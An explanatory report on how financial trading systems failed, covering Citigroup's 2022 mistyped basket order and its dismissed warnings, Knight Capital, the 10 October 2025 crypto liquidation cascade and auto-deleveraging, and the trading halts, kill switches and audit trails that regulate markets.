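Before the order system sent any orders, a box appeared on the trader's screen with 711 warnings. The trader could see the first 18 and had to scroll to read the others. Sixty-five were about hard blocks, which nobody on the desk could override. The rest were about soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with a single click, without scrolling.

The list had about two warnings for each order in the basket, so a larger mistake made it longer and harder to read. The most useful warning would have been about the basket's total value, since the desk had a soft block at $100 million. But the missing price data also prevented the system from finding the total, and the warning at the bottom of the list showed only that the total was unavailable.

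A clearer display might not have been enough. After dismissing the warnings, the trader clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

One likely reason is warning fatigue, in which people who get many harmless alerts stop paying attention to them. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had dismissed a price-limit warning that turned out to matter, and told the firm that traders often saw that box because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had found three months earlier that nobody was monitoring whether such overrides in the region were appropriate. But neither notice establishes what the trader was thinking in 2022, and the layout of the box could have hidden the problem even from someone seeing it for the first time.

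The trading system also sent 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on scheduled leave and had handed the task to a desk that mainly served outside clients. As share prices fell, this desk answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation. It did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders, and did not pass on the alerts.

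Another team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that the trading system had suspended an order for sending messages too fast. This team emailed the desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. Nobody replied, so the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake partly by luck, while checking at 9:07 that a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal correctly. The risk system should have shown a position of just over $1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if they fell, and that position was growing rapidly. The trader went back to the order system, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

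### European share prices and the fines

An index of large European companies outside Britain fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the start of the selling. The British regulators wrote only that the orders "coincided" with a short-term fall in several indices, but other accounts describe the error as a cause. According to finanzen.at's summary, the German regulator found that the error disrupted the market, and Nordot's *German financial regulator hits Citigroup with fine over trade error* reported that the mistake "triggered" a five-minute sell-off in Stockholm.

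The timing makes it very likely that Citigroup's selling started the fall. But a fall measured from the previous close would include any earlier decline that morning, and neither notice includes an estimate of how much other traders added. Nordot also reported chaos on exchanges as far away as Warsaw. Poland is not among the 13 countries where the orders executed, so if the report is right, other traders must have spread the selling there.

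Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, together more than the trading loss. This was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt firm a further €12.975 million. The Frankfurt firm had outsourced its monitoring of algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024).

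### Who could recognise the mistake

The table compares how quickly people at the two firms noticed and stopped the orders, using local times.

| | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic warning | 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened | 8:56, before any order reached an exchange |
| Someone at the firm notices the unwanted positions | Within minutes of 9:30 | 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began |
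| Orders stop | About 45 minutes after they began | About 14 minutes after they began |
| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |

Knight's staff noticed sooner but took much longer to stop the orders. They could see the positions, but nothing anyone had done that morning explained them. Knight had missed the server several days earlier and had made the decisions about Power Peg seven and nine years earlier. At Citigroup, once the trader noticed that something was wrong, he or she found the source and cancelled the orders in less than four minutes. The trader had entered the orders and still had them on screen, while the other people watching that morning had less information.

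Citigroup's trader could also have prevented the error, because the basket needed the trader's approval before it could go any further. This safeguard failed because the one figure the trader checked was wrong and the warnings were easy to dismiss. Knight's staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, even without knowing the cause, but they had no instructions about when to do this. Disconnecting it would also have interrupted customers' trading, which makes people reluctant to act while they still hope to find the fault.

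### Ordinary causes

Both failures happened because several things went wrong together, much as in Perrow's normal accidents. If the technician had updated all eight servers, Power Peg would not have run. A working counter would have stopped it once each customer's order was filled. At Citigroup, a working price feed would probably have exposed the typing error before the trader sent the basket.

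Still, Hopkins's objection that such accidents have preventable causes fits these cases well. The SEC thought Knight could have prevented its failure with a simple double-check of its servers or a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Both firms already used similar safeguards elsewhere, so the case for them doesn't rest only on hindsight. One of Knight's trading groups had programs that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, and Citigroup had used the hard block that was missing in this case for nine years in New York.

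Both firms had also received warnings. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to set its prices when the market opened, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send orders by mistake. When its compliance staff reviewed its controls for a new SEC rule, they mostly checked that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

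In May 2021, a Citigroup router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share. Staff stopped it 18 minutes after the exchange noticed. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate, so the problem had probably started some time before the exchange noticed. Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off some checks that duplicated others, and a software bug had also switched off the control that catches repeated orders. Monitoring staff received no alert because the control that would have sent it was off.

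That bug resembles Knight's disabled counter because in both cases a change to one part of a system broke another part that nobody retested. An outside reviewer later found that Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time and did not follow an order through all of them. Following an order all the way through could catch an interaction between two of a firm's own systems.

After the 2022 incident, Citigroup introduced a hard block on any basket worth more than $4 billion in total at its London desk. At the index price on the day of the incident, the block would catch any intended sale of more than about $520,000 that a trader typed into the wrong box. A $58 million sale entered with an extra zero would still pass, although it should produce a warning.

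The firms tended to emphasise individual mistakes. Knight's chief executive blamed "knuckleheads" in the technology department, according to a headline in IEEE Spectrum. Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses* quotes a statement in which Citigroup said its case arose "from an individual error". Each case did involve an individual mistake, but the regulators' criticism that nothing stopped it is more useful, because people will always mistype numbers and miss steps.

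Both firms' unwanted orders are poor examples of emergent behaviour in a market, because each firm could have reproduced its fault without any other traders. Knight could have sent one flagged order through the eighth server to a simulated exchange, and Citigroup could have typed a number into the wrong box. Other traders were involved in the price swings that followed, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of the fall after Citigroup's orders they caused.

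## The cryptocurrency liquidations of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025 cryptocurrency exchanges closed many of their customers' positions without asking them. The orders that cost Knight and Citigroup so much were mistakes, but here the exchanges' software was mostly following published rules. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) put the total at $19 billion, a record for a single day.

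### Perpetual futures and forced sales

Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin such as bitcoin and, unlike the E-mini, never expire. Because there is no expiry date to bring the contract and coin prices together, regular payments between traders do this instead. When the contract is cheaper than the coin, traders who have bet on a fall (shorts) pay those who have bet on a rise (longs), and when it is more expensive, longs pay shorts. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that centralised crypto exchanges handled nearly $58.5 trillion of perpetuals trading in 2024, over three times their trading in the coins themselves.

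The main attraction is leverage, which means holding a position worth more than the money put up for it. A trader with ten times leverage deposits $10 of margin for a $100 position. Some crypto exchanges allow 125 times, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago. The trader's equity is the margin plus any gains or minus any losses. If equity falls below the maintenance margin, a set percentage of the position's current value, the exchange closes the position in what is called a forced liquidation.

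Suppose a trader buys one contract at 100 with 10 of margin, and the maintenance requirement is 0.5 per cent. At a price of P, the trader's equity is 10 − (100 − P), or P − 90. The exchange sells when

P − 90 = 0.005P, so P = 90/0.995 ≈ 90.45

A fall of about 9.5 per cent is therefore enough to trigger liquidation. With 125 times leverage and the same requirement, a fall of 0.3 per cent would be enough.

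The table adds three more invented traders with ten times leverage, who bought at slightly lower prices. Each forced sale uses up resting buy orders and lowers the price by 0.50.

| Trader | Bought at | Margin | Exchange sells at | Price after the forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.00 | 10.00 | 90.45 | 89.95 |
| B | 99.50 | 9.95 | 90.00 | 89.45 |
| C | 99.00 | 9.90 | 89.55 | 88.95 |
| D | 98.00 | 9.80 | 88.64 | No sale |

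Bad news only has to push the price down to 90.45. Selling A's contract then takes the price past B's limit, and selling B's takes it past C's. This is a liquidation cascade. It works like the volume loop of 2010, except that the price carries the effect from one sale to the next. The cascade ends before reaching D, but if market makers had left and each sale lowered the price by 1.00, D would lose the position too.

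### Auto-deleveraging

If the exchange can only sell A's contract for 88, A has lost 12 but had deposited only 10. Somebody on the other side of the market is owed the missing 2. Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover such losses, but in a bad enough crash the fund runs out, or there are no buyers.

The last resort is auto-deleveraging (ADL), in which the exchange closes winning positions to cover losses it cannot otherwise meet. Every long has a short opposite it, so the exchange can cancel a bankrupt long against a profitable short at a price that keeps it solvent. Most exchanges choose the shorts by multiplying each trader's percentage profit by their leverage. A trader with a 15 per cent profit and ten times leverage scores 150, while one with a 40 per cent profit and twice leverage scores 80. The exchange closes the first trader's position completely before it touches the second's,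 as *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) explains.

When auto-deleveraging (ADL) closes a winning position, the trader keeps the profit made so far but loses any further gain. This matters most to traders who sold futures to hedge coins they own, because they lose the hedge during the crash and still hold the coins. Traditional exchanges have also had to impose losses on winning traders. When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades that had already taken place. ADL at least follows a rule that traders can read beforehand.

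### From the tariff announcement to the low

Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging* dates the first anxiety to Thursday 9 October, when China tightened its restrictions on rare earth exports. On Friday evening President Trump responded with new tariffs on Chinese goods. The Wire China's *Made in China, Banned in China* (2026) gives the rate as 130 per cent, while BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin-Beben* (2026) reports an additional 100 per cent. The higher figure presumably includes tariffs already in force. Within hours bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to $105,000, and some other large coins lost around half their value.

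The times below are in UTC and come from Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025). The figure for Hyperliquid, a rival exchange, comes from Garcia Seuma's *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Extreme price swings begin |
| After 21:18 | Some parts of Binance's platform fail briefly |
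| 21:19 | Hyperliquid's worst minute, with $641 million of forced sales |
| 21:20–21:21 | Prices reach their lowest point |
| After 21:36 | Three tokens that Binance accepts as collateral fall far below their usual value |

The $19 billion total is less reliable than its wide use suggests. insights4vc, in *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, attributes over $10 billion of forced closures to Hyperliquid. Yet according to Chitra, all decentralised exchanges, including Hyperliquid, together account for only a little over 8 per cent of perpetuals trading. Either Hyperliquid's customers had borrowed far more than customers elsewhere, or the total missed a lot of forced selling on other exchanges. The second explanation is quite possible, because Hyperliquid's records are public and Binance's mostly aren't. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), an earlier paper by Garcia Seuma, reports that Binance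 no longer supplies files of individual liquidations for any date, so researchers have to infer forced sales from their effects.

The $19 billion is the value of the liquidated positions, not the amount that traders lost. At ten times leverage, positions of that size would need only $1.9 billion of margin.

### Collateral priced in an empty market

Binance let traders use several tokens as margin, including USDe, which its issuer Ethena designed to trade at a dollar, and WBETH and BNSOL, which represent holdings of the coins ether and SOL. David Canellis, who writes a crypto newsletter, explained that Binance valued all three at their current prices on its own order books. This worked until the buyers on those order books disappeared. USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance, according to the market-data company CoinGecko.

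Suppose a trader has a $10,000 long position with $1,500 of USDe as margin, and the position has lost $950, leaving equity of $550. If Binance then values the USDe at 65 cents, the margin is worth $975 and equity is $25, below the maintenance requirement of about $45. The exchange closes the position, even though the coin's price hasn't moved since the loss and the USDe may be worth a dollar again within the hour.

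Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had lost positions in this way. It also admitted that delays in internal transfers had prevented some people from adding margin in time, and promised to compensate them for verified losses. Bloomberg put the total compensation on offer at around $600 million.

Some of the strangest prices had other causes. Certain small coins had few recent buy orders left, so they sold at the prices in forgotten orders, some placed in 2019, much as US shares had traded at stub quotes in 2010. One coin appeared to cost nothing because Binance had recently changed the number of decimal places and the screen rounded its price to zero.

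### Twelve minutes of auto-deleveraging

Hyperliquid lets anyone deposit and withdraw without giving a name, and records trades on a public ledger. When its software can't sell a failing position in the order book, a backstop fund can take it over. At 21:19, the fund absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales, while $64 million reached the order book. When the fund also ran out of capacity, Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging (ADL) to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes.

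Chitra, who works for the crypto risk-management firm Gauntlet, compared these closures with the smallest reduction in winners' profits that would have covered the losses. He estimated that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more than it needed. Campbell and colleagues point out that his model reduces traders' profits directly, whereas a real exchange closes contracts, so his estimate depends on how he converts between the two. They found that Hyperliquid tended to close accounts completely, with little regard to leverage. They propose reducing the most highly leveraged accounts first, and only until their leverage matches that of the next highest. They calculate that this would have left the exchange with a smaller expected loss.

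Being closed out may have helped some traders with profitable shorts. Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis of the public ledger by Jia and others, who found that the exchange bought back the shorts near the bottom of the market, before the rebound could reduce their owners' profits. Results varied from trader to trader, and nobody could have known at 21:20 that prices were about to recover.

### How far forced sales fed on themselves

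Most accounts of the day describe a chain reaction. Garcia Seuma tested this with Hyperliquid's record of bitcoin trades by estimating a branching ratio, the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes. He multiplied two measured quantities: how far a dollar of forced selling moved the price, and how many dollars of positions reached their limits for a given move. If the ratio is λ and an initial shock forces sales of V, the total is

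V + λV + λ²V + … = V/(1 − λ)

At a ratio of 0.5, total selling is twice the initial amount, at 0.9 it is ten times that amount, and at 1 the selling continues until nothing is left to sell.

Garcia Seuma found a ratio of 0.03 on the previous day and just under 0.2 between 20:50 and 21:20. At 0.2, every $100 of forced selling leads to only $25 more. The fall on Hyperliquid therefore seems to have reached limits that many traders had set at similar levels, with the forced sales themselves adding fairly little to it. He attributes this weak effect partly to the backstop fund, since a position that never reaches the order book can't push the price down.

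He checked this by dividing the $733 million of forced sales in the order book during the whole cascade by the $644 million in the first half-hour, which gives a ratio of 1.14. This check is weak because it treats all forced sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock. If sales at 21:05 set off others at 21:10, the later ones still count as part of that shock. The main estimate avoids this problem, but it relies on averages over a period when conditions were changing by the minute.

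A more serious limitation, which he acknowledges, is that he measured only one exchange. In a hypothetical market of six equal-sized exchanges whose prices arbitrageurs keep together, a dollar of forced selling on any exchange might cause 15 cents of further forced selling on each of the six. Someone who studied one exchange would find a ratio of 0.15 and conclude that the cascade adds less than a fifth to the initial selling. But the ratio for the whole market would be 0.9, and the cascade would multiply the initial selling by ten. Nobody has measured the ratio across exchanges for 10 October, and Binance's missing records would make that difficult.

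### Four explanations

Binance has faced the most criticism. Cathie Wood of the investment firm Ark Invest blamed a "software glitch" there, and Protos' *Lawsuits are piling up against Binance over Oct. 10* (2026) reported new lawsuits and arbitration claims. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations "far-fetched". In its defence, Binance mainly points out that its collateral tokens collapsed about 15 minutes after the market's low. Garcia Seuma's data provide some independent support. On Hyperliquid, 88 per cent of the forced selling after 20:50 took place within 30 minutes, before the tokens collapsed.

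This is good evidence that the mispriced collateral didn't start the crash, but Binance may still have made it worse. The exchange dates only the "severe" mispricing to after 21:36, and parts of its platform were failing before the low. In a review summarised by Cryptonewz (2026), Binance said that about 75 per cent of liquidations occurred before its prices went wrong, which leaves about a quarter that came later. Binance also argued that forced sales were a small share of its total trading. CME Group made the same argument about the mutual fund's sales in 2010, and it is weak here for the same reason.

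In an earlier crash, on 19 May 2021, Binance's website failed and locked customers out. Tim Baumgartner found that the forced-liquidation software kept running while customers could neither close their positions nor add margin.

Leverage is the second explanation, and in one sense it must be right, because only leveraged positions can be forcibly liquidated. insights4vc estimated that 87 per cent of the closed positions were longs. Star Xu, head of the rival exchange OKX, accused Binance of encouraging the build-up of leverage by paying 12 per cent interest on USDe. A trader with 100 USDe could borrow 80 dollars against it, buy 80 more USDe, borrow 64 dollars against that, and so on, ending up with nearly 500 USDe and 400 dollars of debt. A 20 per cent fall in USDe's price would then wipe out the original stake. Binance disputes this account, and Xu has an obvious interest in it. More importantly,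 Garcia Seuma found that the amount of leverage in the market before a cascade did not predict its severity.

That may be because severity depends so much on whether buyers stay. Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) reported that order books emptied as market makers withdrew. On Hyperliquid, the quoted price impact of a trade rose to between three and nine times its usual level in six major contracts. Molly White collected the reactions in her newsletter. One tracking service accused market makers of abandoning their responsibility, and an analyst alleged that they had withdrawn together at the most profitable moment. Others saw the withdrawal as normal caution by firms that had no duty to stay.

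The market makers' withdrawal is well documented, but any agreement to withdraw is not, and they had reasons to leave without one. Oramas (2025), in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg*, reported that strain on exchanges' systems had blocked some market makers and made it harder to trade between venues. Auto-deleveraging (ADL) could also have closed their hedges. If so, the explanations based on exchange faults and on the loss of market makers partly overlap.

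The fourth theory is manipulation. ForkLog, a crypto news site, repeated a claim that attackers sold $90 million of USDe on Binance to trigger liquidations, and made $192 million from shorts they had opened on Hyperliquid minutes before Trump's announcement. The USDe sale is unlikely to have been the trigger, because the token collapsed so late. The shorts are suspicious if the reported timing is right, but they would suggest that someone knew or guessed the announcement was coming, not that this person caused the crash.

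Most likely, the tariff news started the fall, leveraged positions and departing market makers made it much deeper, and faults at Binance then caused further losses. How much each contributed is unknown.

### Simulated traders on margin

In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, Novotny (2026) built an artificial market with 30 leveraged traders, 10 market makers and some trend followers. Its most important setting is the anchor, which is how closely other traders tie their resting orders to a fixed fair value rather than the latest price. With a full anchor, no trader suffered a forced sale, even at eight times leverage. Adding a burst of outside selling caused 89 breaches of traders' margin limits, after which the price recovered. With no anchor, there were over 16,000 breaches even without outside selling, and one side of the order book was empty 66 per cent of the time.

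Crises became more likely as traders' margin buffer shrank. This is the fall in price that a trader can survive before the first forced sale. It depends on both leverage, L, and the maintenance requirement, m:

buffer = (1/L − m)/(1 − m)

For the trader who bought at 100, this gives the 9.5 per cent buffer calculated earlier. Raising the maintenance requirement from 0.5 to 5 per cent cuts the buffer to 5.3 per cent. A stricter requirement protects the exchange, which sells while the trader still has money left, but it also makes forced selling start sooner.

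*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (Novotny, 2026) examines two such markets trading side by side. When market makers withdrew from the calm market because the other was in trouble, the calm market's order book thinned, but no crisis started there. None of the six connections Novotny tried between the markets spread the crisis. This is only weak evidence against contagion on 10 October, when the exchanges were trading the same coins and reacting to the same news.

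*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest how different kinds of traders behave. From 500 simulations, it estimates that lower leverage would cut the crash rate from 17.6 to 13.6 per cent, but its measure of leverage does not include borrowing. The measure combines the speed and acceleration of the price and divides by its volatility, so the result means that crashes are rarer when the price has been moving less abruptly. The lower rate also comes from a statistical model of the 500 runs, not from running the market again with less leverage. With uninformative assumptions in place of the language model's suggestions, the crash rate was only 0.8 per cent, so the results depend heavily on the assumed behaviour.

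A simulation can establish that a mechanism can produce a crisis, but not that it operated on a particular evening. A researcher would need the actual positions, margin limits and resting orders on each exchange to establish that. Neither of Novotny's papers fits a model to data from 10 October, and Pham and colleagues' data end in December 2024.

### Public rules and unforeseeable results

Hyperliquid comes close to full disclosure. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that the exchange publishes its rules for liquidation and autodeleveraging (ADL) and carries them out on a ledger that anyone can read. A customer could have worked out the price at which the exchange would close their own position and, with enough effort, the prices at which it would close everyone else's.

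But that price also depended on sales at other exchanges, whose customers' limits were not public. Even a complete list of those limits would not have shown when market makers would leave or whether Binance's transfers would work. ADL was even harder to predict, because a trader's place in the queue depends on everyone else's profits and leverage at that moment. Although the rules were public, the traders who lost their hedges had agreed to a risk they could not estimate.

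Some of this is ordinary secrecy, which disclosure could fix. If every exchange published its customers' limits without their names, somebody could add up how much forced selling would follow a 5 or 10 per cent fall. Garcia Seuma names such a map of forced selling as the one promising predictor he could not test. But publishing it would also show where a deliberate push on the price would do the most damage.

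### Changes since the crash

Oramas reported within days that Binance had stopped valuing wrapped tokens such as WBETH at distressed market prices. It now uses the conversion ratio, the amount of the underlying coin that each token represents. An empty order book can't change that ratio, but if a token loses its value for a good reason, the exchange may keep accepting it as sound collateral for too long.

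NDTV Profit's *One Year After $19 Billion Crash, Crypto Faces A New Reality* reported that some exchanges had strengthened their liquidation systems and that US regulators were planning guidelines on collateral and margin. Open positions in bitcoin perpetual futures more than halved in the six months after the crash and remained well below their peak. Unlike US share exchanges, crypto exchanges still have no common rule for pausing trading together, and a market maker quoted in the article warned that liquidity could still disappear quickly. Perpetual futures have also spread to shares and commodities, where open positions have grown from almost nothing to more than $17 billion in a year, largely on Hyperliquid.

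## Trading halts, kill switches and audit trails

Crypto exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in October 2025. Share and futures markets in the United States and Europe have rules that halt trading once prices have moved too far, and others that limit what a firm can send to an exchange. These should work even if nobody understands what is going wrong. Other rules create records that should let investigators work it out later. Regulators wrote most of the current rules after the crash of 6 May 2010.

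### Limits on orders before they reach an exchange

Some American brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC proposed to end this in January 2010 and adopted the market access rule, known as 15c3-5, that November. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look mistaken in price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these limits itself. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight, whose $2 million limit was not connected to any system that could stop an order.

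The EU's equivalent took effect in January 2018 and is more detailed. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to test them and limit their orders. A technical regulation, RTS 6, sets out these duties in detail. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. The table lists the five automatic checks that RTS 6 requires, with an invented example of something each would miss.

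| Check | What it blocks | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from the market | A long series of sales, each close to the latest price |
| Maximum order value | A single order worth too much | Hundreds of orders just below the limit |
| Maximum order volume | A single order for too many shares | A small order that a faulty program keeps repeating |
| Message limit | Too many messages in a given time | One enormous order |
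| Repeated-execution throttle | A strategy that has already traded a set number of times | A mistake that does its damage in one trade |

Knight's orders were mostly tiny, so only the last two checks had much chance of stopping them. At Citigroup, 291 orders each passed the limits for a single order, although together they were worth $196 billion. None of the five checks limits the value of a whole basket.

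The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed firms' checks in 2024 because of the 2022 crash in Nordic shares, which followed Citigroup's error. According to ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had the checks, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA explains that a limit is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and that traders should not be able to get round one by splitting an order. Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. This is an improvement on a box that lets a trader dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click, but retyping may well fail to catch an error if the trader believes that the wrong number, such as 58 million, is right.

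Firms set the thresholds themselves, based on how much risk they want to take and how liquid the market is. No single figure would suit every firm, but a limit that protects a large bank's capital can be far too loose to protect a thin order book. These checks also do little about intentional orders. The mutual fund that sold 75,000 E-minis in 2010 meant to sell all of them, at whatever price its program could get.

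### Testing and the kill switch

Firms must test a program before they use it and again after any material change. ESMA considers a change material if it may alter the program's behaviour, as a new data feed, a new market or a change to the kill switch's logic might. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. A firm's systems must also be able to handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

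The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes how ten principal trading firms in Britain apply these rules. All ten had adequate checks on orders, and they introduced new programs slowly, with small pilot trades. Their testing was less consistent. Some firms ran unsophisticated simulations or covered too few market conditions, and firms that used other companies' programs relied on the suppliers' simulation tests. At some firms, compliance staff did not know enough about the technology to challenge the traders.

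The FCA based its review on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. The review did not include banks such as Citigroup, so its favourable finding about order checks is little evidence of whether a bank could make the same mistake again.

Some firms in the review tested their programs on recorded prices from past periods of stress. These tests show how a program would have traded, but the recorded prices don't change in response to its orders. If the program sells 10,000 shares in the simulation, the next price is the same as if it had sold none. The simulation therefore leaves out the feedback loops that made the events of 2010 and 2016 so severe, unless the firm adds a model of how other traders respond.

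RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange it uses. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, but a person usually has to decide whether to use the switch. Knight's staff noticed their problem within minutes but kept the router running while they looked for the fault. A kill switch also leaves the firm with the positions it has already built up, and if many market makers use theirs in the same minute, they empty the order book. ESMA expects firms to be able to stop outsourced programs without the supplier's consent.

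### Market-wide halts and price bands

All US share exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13 per cent, unless either happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. An earlier version of the rule, with a first threshold of 10 per cent, did not halt trading on 6 May 2010 because the fall was slightly smaller. The 7 per cent threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

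A rule called limit up-limit down applies to individual shares. Exchanges introduced it from April 2013, and it prevents trades outside a band around the share's recent price:

band limits = reference price × (1 ± percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share priced above $3, the limits are normally 5% above and below the reference price, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If sellers are offering shares at $38 and nobody has bought them all within 15 seconds, every exchange stops trading the share for five minutes. Trading then resumes with an auction.

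The band moves with the price. The reference changes when the five-minute average has moved by at least 1 per cent, so if the average falls to $39.50, the band becomes roughly $37.53 to $41.48. The rule therefore limits how fast the price can move, but not how far. If a share falls steadily by 1 per cent a minute, with trades spread evenly over time, the five-minute average is only about 2.5 per cent above the latest price. Even allowing for the delay in updating the reference, the share stays inside its band and could lose a tenth of its value in just over ten minutes without a halt.

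Very short spikes can also fit inside the band. In the Goldman Sachs spike of October 2008, the price fell 1.6 per cent, which a 5 per cent band would have allowed. The bands are better at preventing trades like those made at one cent in 2010.

### 24 August 2015

The bands had their hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares alarmed investors around the world. Before the New York share market opened, E-mini futures fell to the lowest price the exchange allowed. From the opening to the end of the day, limit up-limit down triggered 1,278 halts in 471 securities. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange.

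A fund of this kind should be worth about as much as the shares it holds. Market makers keep the two prices close by buying the fund when it is cheap and selling its holdings, which requires prices for those holdings. Suppose a fund holds ten shares in equal amounts. Seven are trading and have fallen by 6 per cent. The other three are halted, and a market maker thinks they could reopen between 5 and 25 per cent down. The fund has lost between 5.7 and 11.7 per cent of its value. A careful market maker will assume a loss near 11.7 per cent when it bids, or stop bidding, because it also cannot sell the halted shares as a hedge.

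The fund's price can then hit the lower limit of its own price band and trigger another halt, so market makers lose a price they use to value similar funds. A rule meant to calm trading in one share at a time made hundreds of others harder to value. One Vanguard fund of consumer goods companies fell 32 per cent at its worst, while the shares it held fell by only about 9 per cent.

The bands also slowed the recovery. If a fund worth $90 reopened at $70, a 10 per cent band would let it rise only to $77 before another halt. After reopening at $77, its next limit would be $84.70, and it could trade at $90 only after a further halt. A reopening auction can in principle reach the right price in one step, but the exchange that listed most of these funds limited how far an auction price could move.

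The market-wide halt was not triggered, partly because the S&P 500 index included stale prices. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange had not opened several minutes into the session, so the index still used their prices from Friday. It fell at most 5.3 per cent below its previous close. SPY, a fund that tracks the index, fell as much as 7.8 per cent, enough to trigger a 15-minute halt if the rule had used the fund's price.

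It is hard to say whether the day would have gone better without price bands. They probably prevented some trades at even worse prices, and the slow opening in New York and nervous market makers would have caused trouble anyway. Exchanges later changed the reopening auctions. If buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within the permitted range, the halt now lasts another five minutes and the range widens.

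This problem also differs from the one in 2010, when a five-second pause in E-mini trading came just before the recovery. That pause stopped one contract, whose price many others followed, and everyone could still see the prices of the underlying shares. In 2015, the halts affected hundreds of securities at different times.

### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell by 5 per cent and closed the market if the index fell by 7 per cent. On 7 January the first halt came within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the index reached the second limit within minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule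 that night.

The timing is striking, but Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too, and a market in a panic would also reach both limits quickly. Results from studies with more data are mixed. In 2003, Cho, Russell and two colleagues examined Taiwan, where shares could not move by more than 7 per cent in a day. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit. In 2007, Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain. The results may differ because reaching a limit in Spain led to a short auction, whereas in Taiwan it could keep a seller waiting until the next day.

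Hautsch and Horvath studied pauses in individual US shares on Nasdaq in 2019. Traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. The pauses tended to break price trends and helped establish a price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards. So a pause gives traders time to reconsider but doesn't necessarily calm them.

### An audit trail for shares and options

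On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of all orders for US shares and share options. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for it in 2016, but the exchanges did not report that the system was fully working until July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives this history.

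Investigators previously had to combine records from many sources, which was slow and prone to error. One source, the electronic blue sheet system, still exists but covers only completed trades, so investigators can't use it to find spoof orders.

The Consolidated Audit Trail records each stage of an order's life. For example, a fund might ask a broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker sends 4,000 to one exchange and 6,000 to a second broker, who sells 5,000 and cancels the rest. Each firm reports its own part with an identifier, and the system links the reports into one history. The system also gives every customer a code, so a regulator can follow the same customer across several brokers.

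This would have saved the SEC's staff a lot of work in 2010, but only on part of the crash, because the trail does not cover futures and the crash began in E-mini futures. If the same thing happened again, investigators would still have to match the SEC's records with those of the futures exchange, which uses different customer codes.

### Cost and privacy

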